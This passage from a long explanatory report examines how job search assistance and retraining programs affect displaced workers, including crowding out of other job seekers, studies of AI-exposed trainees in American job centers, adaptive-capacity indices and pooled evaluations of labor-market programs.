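| What the study measured | Having a long-term job after 8 months | Leaving unemployment within 3 months | Leaving unemployment within 3 months |
| Gap between helped and unhelped | +2.5 points | +9.2 | +3.4 |
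| Effect on the helped | +0.4 | +5.9 | +1.8 |
| Effect on the unhelped | −2.1 | −3.3 | −1.5 |

In all three countries, job seekers who got no help in places with a program did worse than similar job seekers in places without one, so ordinary trials of job search assistance overstate its effect on overall employment. In France and Sweden, this harm was greatest where jobs were scarce, which the Danish study did not test. The Danish test of online job advice also suggests that helped job seekers take jobs from others, since the benefit shrank where most job seekers got the advice.

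Results differ between countries on whether any gain remains after subtracting the losses to other job seekers. Cheung and colleagues suggest that Sweden did better than France because it helped a broader group of people and reached them sooner. People in a broader group look for more kinds of jobs, so they are less likely to compete for the same ones.

Some crowding out may be acceptable if it moves jobs toward people who would otherwise wait longest. In Sweden, people with little schooling, immigrants and people with long histories of unemployment seemed to gain most from the meetings, while the losses were spread more evenly, though most of these differences were not statistically significant. If the differences are real, the program distributed unemployment more fairly and also slightly reduced it.

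### Whether employers create more jobs

Crowding out should be small when employers respond to easier hiring by creating jobs. Suppose a hospital spends $500 a week on temporary cover and advertising while it looks for a billing clerk. If hiring takes ten weeks, filling the job costs $5,000. If a job center sends good candidates and shortens hiring to six weeks, the cost falls to $3,000. If the job would bring in $4,000 more than its wages, it is worth creating only in the second case. Even without new jobs, filling a vacancy four weeks sooner adds four weeks of work.

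Crowding out should be large when the number of vacancies is fixed. A hospital with a frozen budget will not hire a second clerk just because the first was easy to find, and neither will a firm that has lost its customers in a recession. Every job that a helped applicant gets is then one that someone else doesn't get. That person can soon find a similar job in a tight labor market but may wait months in a slack one.

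Some evidence suggests that employers respond, but slowly. Vacancies in the two Danish counties rose faster than elsewhere, and the difference was largest in May and June 2006, three or four months after the last people entered the trial. In Sweden, vacancies did not change during the spring part of the trial and were roughly 7% higher than expected in the autumn, though this difference was at best marginally statistically significant. A trial lasting a few months may therefore show more crowding out than a permanent program would cause.

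Both groups of economists built models to estimate the effect of giving every job seeker the help. In the Swedish model, unemployment would fall by about 0.2 percentage points, and the savings on benefits would roughly pay for the meetings. If employers had not yet had time to react during the trial, unemployment would fall by about 1 percentage point. If participants were 20% of the people competing for jobs instead of the assumed 31%, unemployment would rise slightly, because the measured losses would have fallen on more people. Cheung, Egebark and colleagues (2025), the published version of the study, concludes that the overall assessment depends on how crowding out affects the labor market and how far firms react.

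The Danish model gives less favorable results. The usual calculation, which compares participants' benefits with those of non-participants, shows the program saving the government 14,158 kroner (about €1,900) per participant. In the model, extending the program to everyone would leave unemployment almost unchanged and raise spending on benefits and the program by 4%. This is because participants in the model find it easier to apply and send more applications, so employers more often lose their chosen candidate to another firm. But the economists inferred the number of applications from the model instead of observing it, and the Swedish records, which include applications, show no such increase.

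### Does retraining crowd out fewer people?

In principle it should, if it moves people into occupations that are short of workers. Suppose 100 laid-off clerks are competing for 60 office jobs, while local hospitals have 20 vacancies for surgical technologists that they can't fill. Coaching some of the clerks changes who gets the 60 jobs but not how many clerks find work. If 20 clerks train as technologists and fill the hospital vacancies, only 80 are left competing for the office jobs. Their chances rise from 60% to 75%, so the effect on the unhelped is positive:

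0.20 × 40 + 0.80 × 15 = +20 points

This depends on the shortage. If the hospitals already had enough qualified applicants, the 20 new technologists would take jobs from 20 other people who had never been clerks. A study that followed only the clerks would miss those losses and still report a gain of 20 points. Training many people for one occupation can also lower its pay. Crépon and colleagues cite a similar argument by Heckman, Lochner and Taber that tuition subsidies raise students' earnings less when so many people use them that the return to education falls.

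There is little direct evidence on whether trainees take jobs from others. Ferracci, Jolivet and van den Berg found that a French training program had a smaller effect in areas where a larger share of unemployed people took part, perhaps because trainees were competing for the same jobs. But if the study measured the effect as the gap between trained and untrained people, the gap could also have shrunk because untrained people faced less competition for their kind of work and did better. Gautier and colleagues note that no lottery decided who trained or how many people trained in each area. The findings therefore depend on the assumption that the study's records captured every important difference between people and between places, which failed badly for Danish courses.

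The American training trials can't show whether helped job seekers take jobs from others, because they randomly assigned people rather than towns. In the Danish caseworker study, the gains from vocational courses came entirely from people who entered a new occupation. This hints that the courses reduced competition for jobs in the old occupations, but the study doesn't show whether the new ones were short of workers.

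## AI-exposed workers in American job centers

Many people who come to American job centers have lost jobs that AI could partly do. Two groups of economists have studied the centers' records and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. One group found that training recently raised AI-exposed workers' pay by about $3,000 a quarter, far more than the WIA trial would suggest. The other found that the centers rarely move people into work that is safer from automation.

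### What an exposure score measures

AI exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Researchers usually estimate it with one of two scores. For the older score, from 2017, annotators rated each task from 1 to 5 on 23 questions about how well machine learning could handle it. Trainees' old occupations averaged 3.47, with a standard deviation of only 0.10, so occupations just above and just below the middle hardly differ.

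Tyna Eloundou and co-authors published the newer score in 2024. It covers large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and counts the tasks that a model could do in half the time or less. Tasks that would also need extra software get half weight:

exposure = share of tasks the model speeds up alone + 0.5 × share it speeds up with extra software

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) lists insurance claims clerks like Carol at 54% exposure to AI. A clerk's job would get that score if a model could speed up 30% of its tasks alone and another 48% with extra software, with the second group counted at half weight.

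Neither score predicts layoffs. If software lets Carol's colleagues work twice as fast, the insurer could dismiss half of them, or it could cut prices, win more customers and keep all the staff. The scores are better at predicting who uses AI. Manning and Aguirre cite an estimated correlation of about 0.67 between exposure and actual use.

### Trainees and people who only got search help

In *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) used records of training that WIOA and its predecessor funded from 2012 to 2024. They compared each trainee with a similar person who went to a job center but got only job search assistance.

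In the latest version of the study, trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,000 a quarter more than the workers they were matched with before 2020, and about $3,000 more by 2022–2024. Another draft reports a rise from $900 to $2,900. Trainees from less exposed occupations had large gains throughout.

Hyman and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to trainees moving into less exposed occupations, as when a customer service representative becomes a truck driver. A smaller part came from the growth of courses in skills useful alongside AI.

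The paper's first version, from August 2025, suggested instead that the recent gains arose because employers short of workers had considered people they would normally pass over, so a certificate counted for more. A shortage of workers should help trainees from all kinds of occupations, and in the first version the gains in every group did come mainly from the recent years. In the latest version, only the exposed workers' gains rose sharply, which fits the new explanation better, but the explanation changed so much between drafts that it is not yet settled.

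### What trainees lost by aiming at exposed jobs

The first version also compared people by the occupation they were training for. It defined high exposure as an above-median score on the older measure. The table shows how much more trainees earned than their matches in the three quarters after leaving the program, in 2010 dollars.

| Trainees | Quarterly pay before | Gain per quarter | Gain as a share of earlier pay |
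|---|---|---|---|
| From highly exposed occupations | $10,949 | $1,466 | 13% |
| From less exposed occupations | $9,680 | $1,945 | 20% |
| Aiming at highly exposed occupations | $11,530 | $1,039 | 9% |
| Aiming at less exposed occupations | $9,340 | $2,272 | 24% |

Hyman and colleagues report a 29% penalty for aiming at AI-intensive work ($1,039 versus $1,466). But those two groups overlap, because many people left one exposed occupation and trained for another. A more informative comparison is between people who aimed at highly exposed occupations and people who aimed at less exposed ones. The first group gained 54% less, a difference of about $4,900 a year.

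Aiming for less exposed jobs would not necessarily have raised everyone's pay by that much. People who aimed for exposed jobs had earned more to begin with, so they had less room to gain. Many of the less exposed jobs, such as nursing, also require a license. A course that leads to a license can raise pay, regardless of AI, because it lets someone into an occupation that is closed to people without one.

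Carol could train as a medical records specialist, which means more work with forms and codes, or as a nurse. Nursing might protect her better, but the course would take longer and she might not like the work.

### How an occupation becomes "AI-retrainable"

In the first version of their paper, Hyman and colleagues estimated that 25% to 40% of occupations are "AI-retrainable", meaning that people from those occupations can retrain for better-paid work that is more exposed to AI. The term doesn't cover successful retraining for less exposed work.

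To calculate the share, the economists compared each trainee's changes in exposure and pay with those of her match. A trainee counts as AI-retrainable if she did at least as well as her match on both. Suppose her exposure score rises by 0.05 and her pay by $900 a quarter, while her match's score rises by 0.02 and his pay by $400. She counts, but she would not if her pay had risen by only $300. An occupation counts if its average trainee meets both conditions.

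By this method, 26% of occupations are AI-retrainable on the older exposure score and 39% on the newer one. Among occupations that were already highly exposed, which matter most here, the shares are only 21% and 23%.

If training had no effect, a trainee would still do better than the worker she was matched with on pay about half the time and on exposure about half the time. If the two outcomes were unrelated, she would do better on both about a quarter of the time. The lower estimates are therefore close to what chance alone would produce.

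Hyman and colleagues also rank occupations with an AI Retrainability Index. For each move from an old occupation to a new one, the index multiplies two numbers:

score = extra rise in AI exposure × extra gain in pay, rescaled to run from 0 to 1

Both are measured against the trainees' matches. The score is negative whenever trainees move to less exposed work than their matches do, even if their pay rises a lot. Only three of 23 broad occupational groups have positive scores: legal work, computing and mathematics, and arts and media. Office and administrative support ranks 22nd, because customer service representatives tend to move into jobs such as truck driving. Health care support ranks 20th, although many nursing assistants become registered nurses and earn much more.

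Legal work ranks first mainly because of paralegals, and one of the jobs they move into is insurance claims clerk. The index therefore counts that move as a success, even though Carol has just lost the same job to software.

### Can the gain really be $3,000 a quarter?

A gain of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year. Year Up raised yearly earnings by $8,251 per person offered a place, and Per Scholas by $4,877. Their effects per person trained would be somewhat larger, but it would still be surprising if vouchers averaging $2,500 raised earnings more than the best sector programs.

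The choice of people to study may partly explain the large gain. The first version began with 1.67 million periods of training and ended with 108,215. It kept only people who had earnings in all three quarters before the program and all three after, with an occupation on record throughout. This left out trainees who finished their course and found no work. Hyman and colleagues got nearly the same result when they included quarters with no earnings, but that check would have added few people without jobs if it still required a recorded occupation in every quarter.

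Records are missing mostly because states and local boards don't have to report occupations. People with and without recorded occupations had similar ages, schooling and earlier pay, which makes the missing records less worrying.

The study also measures earnings only after people leave the program, so it misses the earnings they lose while enrolled, known as the lock-in effect. Trainees from exposed occupations stayed enrolled for about 1.9 quarters longer than their matches. If they earned nothing in that time and their matches earned their old pay, each trainee lost about $20,800. Recovering that would take three and a half years at a gain of $1,466 a quarter, or under two years at $3,000. The actual loss is probably lower, because 30% of these trainees had a job when they enrolled and many of the matches would have been out of work for part of the time.

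The most serious problem is the caseworkers' role in choosing trainees. Caseworkers assess people before approving them for training, and Hyman and colleagues argue that this makes the choice partly random. That would be true if similar people happened to get strict or lenient caseworkers, as in Denmark. But the American records don't identify the caseworker, so nobody can separate the luck of getting a particular caseworker from that caseworker's judgment. An earlier posting of the first version didn't make this argument, and said that people either chose training themselves or followed a caseworker's guidance.

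A caseworker who approves the applicants most likely to finish will make the training look better than it is. In Denmark, the bias made training look worse than it was, and matching did not remove it. The American trainees and the workers they were matched with had almost the same pay in the three quarters before the program, which is reassuring, but Holzer recommends checking at least eight quarters.

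Hyman and colleagues note that comparisons between groups may be more reliable than the size of any one gain. If caseworkers favor strong applicants equally in every occupation, the bias cancels out when one group's gain is subtracted from another's. The same reasoning could support the finding that gains rose over time, but only if the same kinds of people chose training throughout. Someone who chose a course in 2022, when employers were competing for workers, may have been more ambitious than someone who chose one in 2013 because jobs were scarce.

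Most of these people lost their jobs before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, too early for AI to have been the cause. An office clerk who trained in 2014 has the same exposure score as one who trained in 2023. The older score closely follows how much routine office work an occupation involves, so for most of the period the study shows how people fared after leaving jobs that ordinary software was changing.

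### 23 million records and few trainees

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) covers all use of WIOA's services from 2017 to 2023, about 23 million periods of participation. Only about 5% of these periods involved training. Where the records were good enough to tell, 27% of participants returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry.

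Jacobs and Canedy conclude that WIOA did little to make workers resilient to automation. But nearly all of these workers got only job search assistance, which succeeds when a laid-off bookkeeper finds another bookkeeping job, even if the new job is no safer than the old one. The 27% figure also comes from a small part of the data, since only about 1% of records give usable occupations both before and after the program.

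Trainees changed jobs more noticeably. Before training, their most common occupation was customer service representative, which accounted for 4.2% of them. Afterwards, 16.1% were truck drivers and 10% were registered or practical nurses.

To measure success, Jacobs and Canedy built a Retrainability Index that combines pay with how routine the work is. Routine cognitive work follows set mental procedures, as in checking forms, and routine manual work follows set physical ones, as on an assembly line. The formula is:

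index = 0.5 × change in pay − 0.25 × change in routine cognitive work − 0.25 × change in routine manual work

Each change can range from −1 to 1. If Carol's pay score rose by 0.02 and her new job scored 0.20 lower on routine cognitive work, with no change in manual work, her index would be 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06, which counts as a success because it is above zero.

Jacobs and Canedy used routine work instead of AI exposure to measure the automation that workers faced at the time. AI had barely begun to affect jobs before 2023, and exposure scores don't distinguish workers whom AI helps from workers it replaces. They acknowledge that a job change can look safe on this index but be risky because of AI. A warehouse packer who became a paralegal would probably score well, although language models are better at legal drafting than at packing boxes.

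About 61% of trainees had a positive score, compared with 58% of other participants. The positive scores came mostly from pay, which rose for over 75% of trainees, while only 39% moved to less routine cognitive work and 29% to less routine manual work. Some of the pay rise is probably recovery from a temporary drop in earnings before training, known as Ashenfelter's dip, because trainees earned about half as much as other participants before the program.

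Jacobs and Canedy describe trainees' average change in routine work as a small improvement, but their formula implies that trainees moved into slightly more routine work on average. The average changes were +0.17 for pay, +0.02 for routine cognitive work and +0.06 for routine manual work. The formula subtracts the two routine-work changes, which gives an index of 0.065, close to the published 0.06. Adding them would give 0.105.

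The comparison between trainees and others also depends on the weights. Jacobs and Canedy tried 500 random sets of weights on a tenth of the data, and their results imply that the order of the two groups reversed for about 70% of the sets.

Apprenticeships, in which an employer hires people and trains them on the job, did better. About 71% of apprentices had a positive score. When Jacobs and Canedy matched participants with similar people, apprenticeships raised the index by 0.038, while training in general lowered it by 0.009. However, only 1,483 apprentices had matches. Apprentices were also younger than other participants (28 on average, compared with 37), and more of them already had jobs. Employers choose their apprentices, which may explain part of the advantage. Apprentices gained in pay, but their work was no less routine than before.

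### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Both studies use the same federal records, but Hyman and colleagues ask whether people who train earn more than similar people who don't, while Jacobs and Canedy mainly ask where everyone who uses the system ends up. Training could help each person who gets it and still make little difference to the whole group, because so few people get it.

In the matched results, Hyman and colleagues found a 14% gain in annual pay, while Jacobs and Canedy found a slight fall in their index. Both could be true, because the index hardly responds to a 14% raise and a small increase in routine manual work can outweigh it. If quarterly pay in the data runs from $100 to $30,000, a 14% raise would add only about 0.011 to the index, which measures pay in proportional terms. An increase of 0.05 in routine manual work, roughly the gap between trainees and other participants,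 would subtract 0.0125.

The rise to $3,000 may also partly reflect worse results for people without training. In the records of all participants, nearly all of whom had no training, Jacobs and Canedy's average pay score fell from 0.15 for people in the 2020 program year to 0.01 for those in 2023. If the people whom Hyman and colleagues used as matches also did worse, the gap would have grown even if trainees earned no more than before. This can't explain the whole rise, because the first version shows that trainees' own pay after the program was higher in recent years. It would still matter to an adviser, because training can protect people from a worsening market without making them better off than earlier trainees.

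Based on these studies, training probably helped people who left exposed office and service jobs for licensed work such as nursing and truck driving. The gain may have been smaller than $3,000 a quarter, and it may not last beyond the first year. The studies provide little evidence about better-paid workers such as Dana, the laid-off accountant, because exposed trainees earned only about $44,000 a year before the program. Their most common exposed occupations were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk (Harvard Gazette, 2025).

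### Who could cope with losing a job

Exposure scores tend to be highest in well-paid occupations, whose workers often have savings and live near many employers. Manning and Aguirre therefore built an index of adaptive capacity, meaning how well the workers in an occupation could handle losing their jobs. It covers 356 occupations with 95.9% of American workers and combines four ingredients:

| Ingredient | How Manning and Aguirre measure it |
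|---|---|
| Savings | The typical worker's wealth, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt |
| Transferable skills | How closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones |
| Local jobs | How densely employment is packed into the areas where the workers live |
| Age | The share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score |

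All four count equally. The score is a percentile, so 30 means that workers in the occupation are on average better placed than 30% of American workers.

*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) scores occupations by how well their workers could adapt to losing their jobs. Of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average scores, such as web design and financial analysis. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in the lowest quarter for adaptive capacity. Women make up 86% of this last group. The group's share of employment is highest in college towns and state capitals, where universities and governments employ many clerks.

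The 6.1 million people work in ten occupations, and over two-thirds of them are general office clerks and secretaries. Carol is not included, because claims clerks score 30 and the cutoff is 25. Including occupations that score up to 30 would add about 1.3 million people, most of them receptionists. A version of the study listed as a book chapter covers 300 occupations and counts only 3.3 million people. The total depends heavily on the cutoff and the occupations covered, although clerical workers dominate in both versions.

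The index is more useful for comparing Carol's options. Medical secretaries score 23, and their exposure is 62%, compared with 54% for claims clerks. If she retrained as a medical secretary, she would enter a more exposed occupation whose workers are less able to cope with a layoff.

Someone with a high score can still lose a lot of income after a layoff. Savings let people search for longer, but the studies that Manning and Aguirre review mostly find that they have small effects on pay in the next job. One of those studies found that graduates' wages fell by 20% after a layoff, compared with 3% for people who had not finished high school. The index also averages over everyone in an occupation, so a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco gets the same score as a 56-year-old network architect who has spent an entire career at one small company elsewhere. The index can show who may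 need support but not which kind would work, because it does not measure how people respond to training or search help.

Its most important limit is that the evidence behind it comes from layoffs that hit one employer or area while similar jobs survived elsewhere. The formula for transferable skills shows the problem:

transferability = sum of (jobs × similarity × growth factor) ÷ sum of (jobs × growth factor)

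The sums cover all the occupations someone might move to, and the growth factor is 1 plus the official ten-year growth forecast. Suppose Carol could move to one occupation with 100 jobs and a similarity of 0.9, which is forecast to shrink by 20%, or to another with 100 jobs and a similarity of 0.4, which is forecast to grow by 20%. Her score is (72 + 48) ÷ 200, or 0.60. If AI shrinks the more similar occupation by 60% instead, her score falls to 84 ÷ 160, or about 0.53. But if AI halves the forecast number of jobs in both occupations, the top and bottom of the fraction both halve and her score stays at 0.60, even though she has half as many jobs to move to.

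## What the programs have in common and where they differ

Job search assistance got people off benefits within weeks in Nevada and Denmark, while training usually lowered people's earnings before raising them. The programs differed so much in whom they served and what they cost that no two can be cleanly compared.

| Program | Who it served | Labor market | First effect | After two years or more | Cost per person | Crowding out measured? |
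|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada meeting, 2009 | New benefit claimants | Slack | Within 5 weeks | 2.8 points more in work after five years | $201 | No |
| WIA advisers | Job center users | Slack | Within 15 months | +$963 a quarter (survey); nothing by year 3 (employer records) | $847 | No |
| WIA training offer | Job center users | Slack | Loss of $683 in first quarter | No measurable effect | $133 more than advisers | No |
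| Trade Adjustment Assistance | Workers who lost jobs to trade | Tight for most (1990s) | Loss of $10,000 during training | +$50,000 over ten years, yearly gain gone by the tenth | $27,000 | No |
| Wage insurance | The same, aged 50 and over | Slack at first | Work three months sooner | +$18,260 over four years | $3,100 | No |
| Danish courses | Unemployed people on benefits | Recovering | Within six months | +29 hours of work a month | About a third of the earnings gain | No |
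| Per Scholas, second trial | Low-income adults | Slack, then recovering | By year 2 | +14% in year 7, +5% in year 10 | $8,000 | No |
| Danish strict regime, 2005–06 | Newly unemployed people | Fairly tight | Within weeks | No data | Less than it saved in benefits | Yes |
| French agencies | Graduates under 30 | Varied by area | By month 8 | Gap gone by month 12 | Up to €2,100 | Yes |
| Swedish meetings | Newly unemployed people | Varied by area | Within 3 months | No data | About what it saved in benefits | Yes |

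Only three studies measured crowding out, and none of them reports results beyond two years. It is therefore unknown how much of any lasting gain came from participants taking jobs that other job seekers would have gotten.

### How Card, Kluve and Weber combine 207 studies

One way to handle the differences between programs is to pool many of them. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) combines 857 estimates from 207 studies of active labor market programs around the world. It covers training, job search assistance and monitoring, subsidized jobs in private firms, subsidized public jobs, and combinations of these. It excludes financial incentives such as earnings subsidies. Every study had to use data on individuals and either compare participants with people outside the program or adjust statistically for who took part.

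For each program and type of participant, the three economists recorded the effect about one, two and three years after the program ended, where the study gave it. They sorted all 857 estimates into significantly positive, significantly negative and neither. This sorting depends partly on sample size, because a gain of 3 percentage points will count as significant in a study of 20,000 people but probably not in a study of 500. So they put more weight on a second measure, the change in the share of participants with a job, which was available for over 350 of the estimates. They then used regressions to relate the size of the effect to the kind of program, the participants and the state of the economy.

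Programs typically raised participants' chance of having a job by 1 to 3 percentage points in the first year after the program, 3 to 5 points in the second year, and 5 to 12 points after that. For comparison, American men with a two-year college degree are about 10 points more likely to have a job than men who stopped at high school.

Training and subsidized private jobs account for the growth in effects over time. Search help has about the same effect early and late, and subsidized public jobs have small or negative effects throughout. The effect of search help may stay steady because it mainly removes obstacles. J-PAL's *Reducing search barriers for job seekers* lists some of them, including not knowing where to look, the cost of getting to jobs and trouble showing employers what one can do. Removing these obstacles helps people find work sooner, but it doesn't give them new skills that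 would increase the benefit later, as good training does.

The pooled figures make training look better in one respect, because Card and colleagues measure effects from the end of the program and so leave out the work people miss during the course. The WIA trial measured from the lottery, so it included that missed work. A six-month course that leaves people with a 2-point advantage when it ends would look mildly useful by the first method but harmful by the second.

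The figures are also a poor guide to any single program, because effects vary between studies by far more than chance would explain, even among studies of similar precision. Germany supplies 253 of the estimates and the United States only 57. Randomized trials give about the same average as other designs, which is reassuring, but Danish economists found that the usual matching methods made courses look harmful when they were probably helpful. Both findings can be true if some studies overestimate effects and others underestimate them, and Card and colleagues doubt that the errors are mostly in one direction.

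The larger problem in evaluating programs for displaced workers is choosing which outcome to measure. Employment is the easiest outcome to compare across countries, but most of these workers' losses come from lower pay in their next job, as Jacobson and colleagues also stressed in *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* (2005). A program could raise employment by 10 percentage points without reducing the loss in pay.

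### Why older workers gain less

Card and colleagues found smaller average effects for older workers and for young people. The usual explanation for the older group is that they have fewer years to earn back the cost of retraining. David Gray gave this explanation to Canadian legislators in testimony available on openparliament.ca.

Having fewer working years left makes a course a worse investment at 58, but it doesn't explain why fewer people of that age have a job two years after the course, which is what the pooled figures measure. Employers may be part of the reason, since they too have fewer years to recover the cost of hiring and training an older worker. Some older workers can also fall back on a pension or disability benefits and stop looking for work.

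Gray thought that training older workers for one occupation was unreliable unless it was an apprenticeship, where there may be a job opening at the end. He saw more promise in strengthening skills that many employers can use.

### What 56 American trials add

David Roodman and Maxim Massenkoff's review, which Anthropic published in August 2026, is narrower and in some ways more trustworthy. Its averages use only randomized American studies. Roodman is an independent researcher, but Massenkoff works for Anthropic, which sells the kind of AI that may displace workers, and Anthropic's own model extracted the results from the studies. The review is pessimistic, so it is unlikely to be biased toward the conclusion Anthropic might prefer, that retraining works.

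According to Anthropic, offering someone a training place costs about $13,000 and raises employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by roughly $1,000 a year. Work Shift reports slightly lower gains from the same review, about 2 points and $800, perhaps because the two average over different years. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Programs That Work Screen Out Four in Five Applicants* (2026) gives a gain of 2.8 points in the second year and 1.7 points in years three to five, but it is the weakest of the three sources because it is an AI-written summary. If its figures are right, the American gains shrink over the same period in which Card and colleagues found gains growing.

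Extra tax revenue and lower benefit payments return more than half of what the government spends. The programs roughly break even when the gains to everyone are counted, but this depends heavily on how long the gains last. At 3% interest, a gain of $1,000 a year has to continue for about 17 years to cover a cost of $13,000, and a gain of $800 a year for about 23. The people in these trials were mostly young and on low incomes, and many had that long left to work, but a 52-year-old claims clerk does not.

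The American average is an effect per person offered training, which is one reason it looks much smaller than the worldwide figures of 5 to 12 points. If an offer raises the share of people who train by 40 percentage points, a gain of 2.5 points per person offered training is about 6 points for each extra person trained, which is within the range Card and colleagues found for the longer run.

A third pool of studies, from the Inter-American Development Bank, gives results close to those of the American one. *The Effectiveness of Adult Retraining* (2022) covers 40 programs for unemployed workers and finds that they raised the chance of getting a job by 2.6 percentage points. Wages rose by 0.08 of a standard deviation, which would be $1,600 a year if the standard deviation of pay were $20,000. Programs seemed to do better if they taught technical skills, combined classroom teaching with practice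 on the job, or partnered with private firms.

Roodman and Massenkoff also discuss experiments from Europe, but these don't enter the American averages. Work Shift notes that the review also left out community colleges and apprenticeships. The averages therefore miss people who retrain without joining a program, such as a displaced worker who takes a nursing degree at her local college. In a study of unemployed people in Ohio who enrolled in college, Leung and Pei (2023) point out that program evaluations cover only one narrow way of acquiring skills. The averages do include the sector programs, whose gains are several times the average.

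### What a dollar buys, and when

A state could offer each displaced worker either a compulsory meeting, like those in its benefits system, or a place on a typical course. The trial of such meetings in four states found a gain of $465 in the first year and about $160 (0.7%) in the second. We assume that the gain then stops and that the meeting costs $201, as it did in Nevada.

The calculation for the course uses Anthropic's figures of $13,000 and $1,000 a year, with the gain starting in the second year. It also includes an assumed loss of $1,400 in the first year, about twice what the WIA training offer cost people in its first quarter, because courses in these trials lasted six months on average. The table shows the cumulative earnings gain per person offered each service.

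| By the end of | Meeting | Course |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | +$465 | −$1,400 |
| Year 2 | +$625 | −$400 |
| Year 3 | +$625 | +$600 |
| Year 5 | +$625 | +$2,600 |
| Year 10 | +$625 | +$7,600 |

The course overtakes the meeting just after the end of year three. If the course's gain shrank by 40% after the second year, roughly as the figures in The Stochastic Parrot suggest, it would not overtake the meeting until late in year four. An evaluation that stops at two years will therefore tend to favor search help, regardless of the course's eventual value. The WIA trial, the only one here that tested both services on the same kind of people, stopped at about three years.

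These are averages for people who earned little. Carol, the claims clerk, would lose about $14,900 in pay during her course, so the course would have to raise her earnings by much more than $1,000 a year to make up for that loss in a reasonable time.

The meeting returns about $3.10 in earnings per dollar spent, while the course has returned only 58 cents per dollar even after ten years. The $13,000 that pays for one course would pay for about 65 meetings, which would raise earnings by about $40,000 in total, but only if they went to 65 different people. Once everyone has had a meeting or two, more meetings are no longer an alternative to the course, and the state still has to decide whether the course is worth $13,000.

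Crowding out can reverse even the ranking by return per dollar. A course that roughly breaks even over a lifetime returns about $1 per dollar spent. Assuming the course takes no jobs from anyone, the meeting's $3.10 return falls below that if more than two-thirds of the gain comes from other job seekers' losses.

Competition among job seekers can cancel most of a program's gains. In Sweden, the gap between job seekers who received help and those who didn't would suggest a gain of 1.8 points across everyone. The actual gain was 0.25 points, because competition had cancelled about 86% of the apparent gain. The loss was under 10% where unemployment was low, but total where it was high.

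On these figures, search help is better value for money where jobs are plentiful. Training might be better value where jobs are scarce, but this is much less certain. The Swedish trial measured how many people left unemployment within three months, not their earnings over years, and in Denmark most of the harm to other job seekers was a delay in finding work. Trainees may also take jobs from others, and no trial has measured how often.

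### Do programs work better in a slump?

Card and colleagues found that programs have larger effects in recessions, especially short recessions. Recent American records seem to show the opposite. In the first version of their study of WIOA trainees, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues reported that the gains came mostly from the years when the labor market was tightest. The two findings have opposite implications for when a government should expand training.

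The argument for training during a recession is that people give up less to do it. Someone who would have spent six months applying for jobs without success gives up almost nothing by spending that time in class, and if the recession is short, she graduates as employers start hiring again. Recessions also put more people out of work who would normally have kept their jobs, and these people may learn faster.

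Retraining may help more in a tight labor market, because employers give more weight to a certificate when they are short of applicants. In a slump, a firm may have fifty experienced applicants and no reason to consider a beginner with a certificate.

The findings may conflict partly because the researchers measured the labor market at different times. Card and colleagues mainly used growth and unemployment while people were in the program, whereas Hyman and colleagues measured pay in the three quarters after people left. Someone who enrolled in a slump and finished in a recovery would be a recession case in the first study and a tight-market case in the second. Both findings would then be right, and the best time to train would be late in a downturn.

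The two evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance fit this idea, since the one that found a loss followed people who were training as the 2008 recession began. But the labor market is only one possible reason their results differ.

The studies also measure different gains. Card and colleagues' preferred measure is the share of people with a job, which has more room to rise in a slump because so many people in the comparison group are out of work. Hyman and colleagues looked at the pay of people who were working, and employers have more reason to raise pay when workers are scarce.

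Crowding out is a less encouraging explanation for the recession result. Nearly all the studies that Card and colleagues pooled compare participants with other job seekers, who may have lost jobs to them. In Sweden, the gap between the two groups was larger where unemployment was high, even though the meetings did less good there. Card and colleagues acknowledge that their studies leave out crowding out. But half of their estimates are for training, and there is no comparable evidence that trainees crowd out more people in a recession.

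The American result also has weaknesses. Jacobs and Canedy found that outcomes in the same federal records varied with the local economy, but this could also be because more ambitious people choose training in good times. In the latest version of their study, Hyman and colleagues no longer give tight labor markets as the main reason for the gains, so the claim that tight markets make training pay is weaker than it was in 2025.

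To settle the question, economists would need to run a trial of training, because each explanation predicts a different result. The trial would need two lotteries, like the French one, and would have to cover areas with both high and low unemployment. Economists would need to follow everyone for at least four years from the day of the lottery and include courses of different lengths, so that some people started in a slump and finished in a recovery.

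| If the reason is | The trial would find |
|---|---|
| Training costs people less in a slump | Smaller early losses for people who enroll when unemployment is high |
| Employers value certificates more in a tight market | Larger gains for people who finish when unemployment is low, whenever they started |
| Crowding out | Gains in slack areas that shrink when compared with areas that have no program |
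| More ambitious people train in good times | No difference between tight and slack markets once a lottery decides who trains |

Such a trial would take most of a decade. States could instead add a code to each WIOA participant's file showing which caseworker handled it, which would cost very little. Where people get a caseworker more or less by chance, economists could then compare participants assigned to strict and lenient caseworkers, as they did in Denmark, and estimate the effect of training separately for each year and local labor market.

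## Which responses hold up if AI displaces workers faster and in more occupations

No past program has dealt with job losses that were at once fast, widespread and permanent. The recession after 2008 hit most occupations quickly, but most kinds of work came back. Chinese imports destroyed jobs permanently, though this took years and affected a small part of the workforce. If AI displaced people quickly across many office occupations, longer unemployment benefits would be the most dependable response, because they don't depend on employers hiring. The best training could still pay for itself, but only a small share of displaced workers could get it.

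### Fewer first jobs, but no wave of layoffs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most recent American figures. It uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms that together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start).

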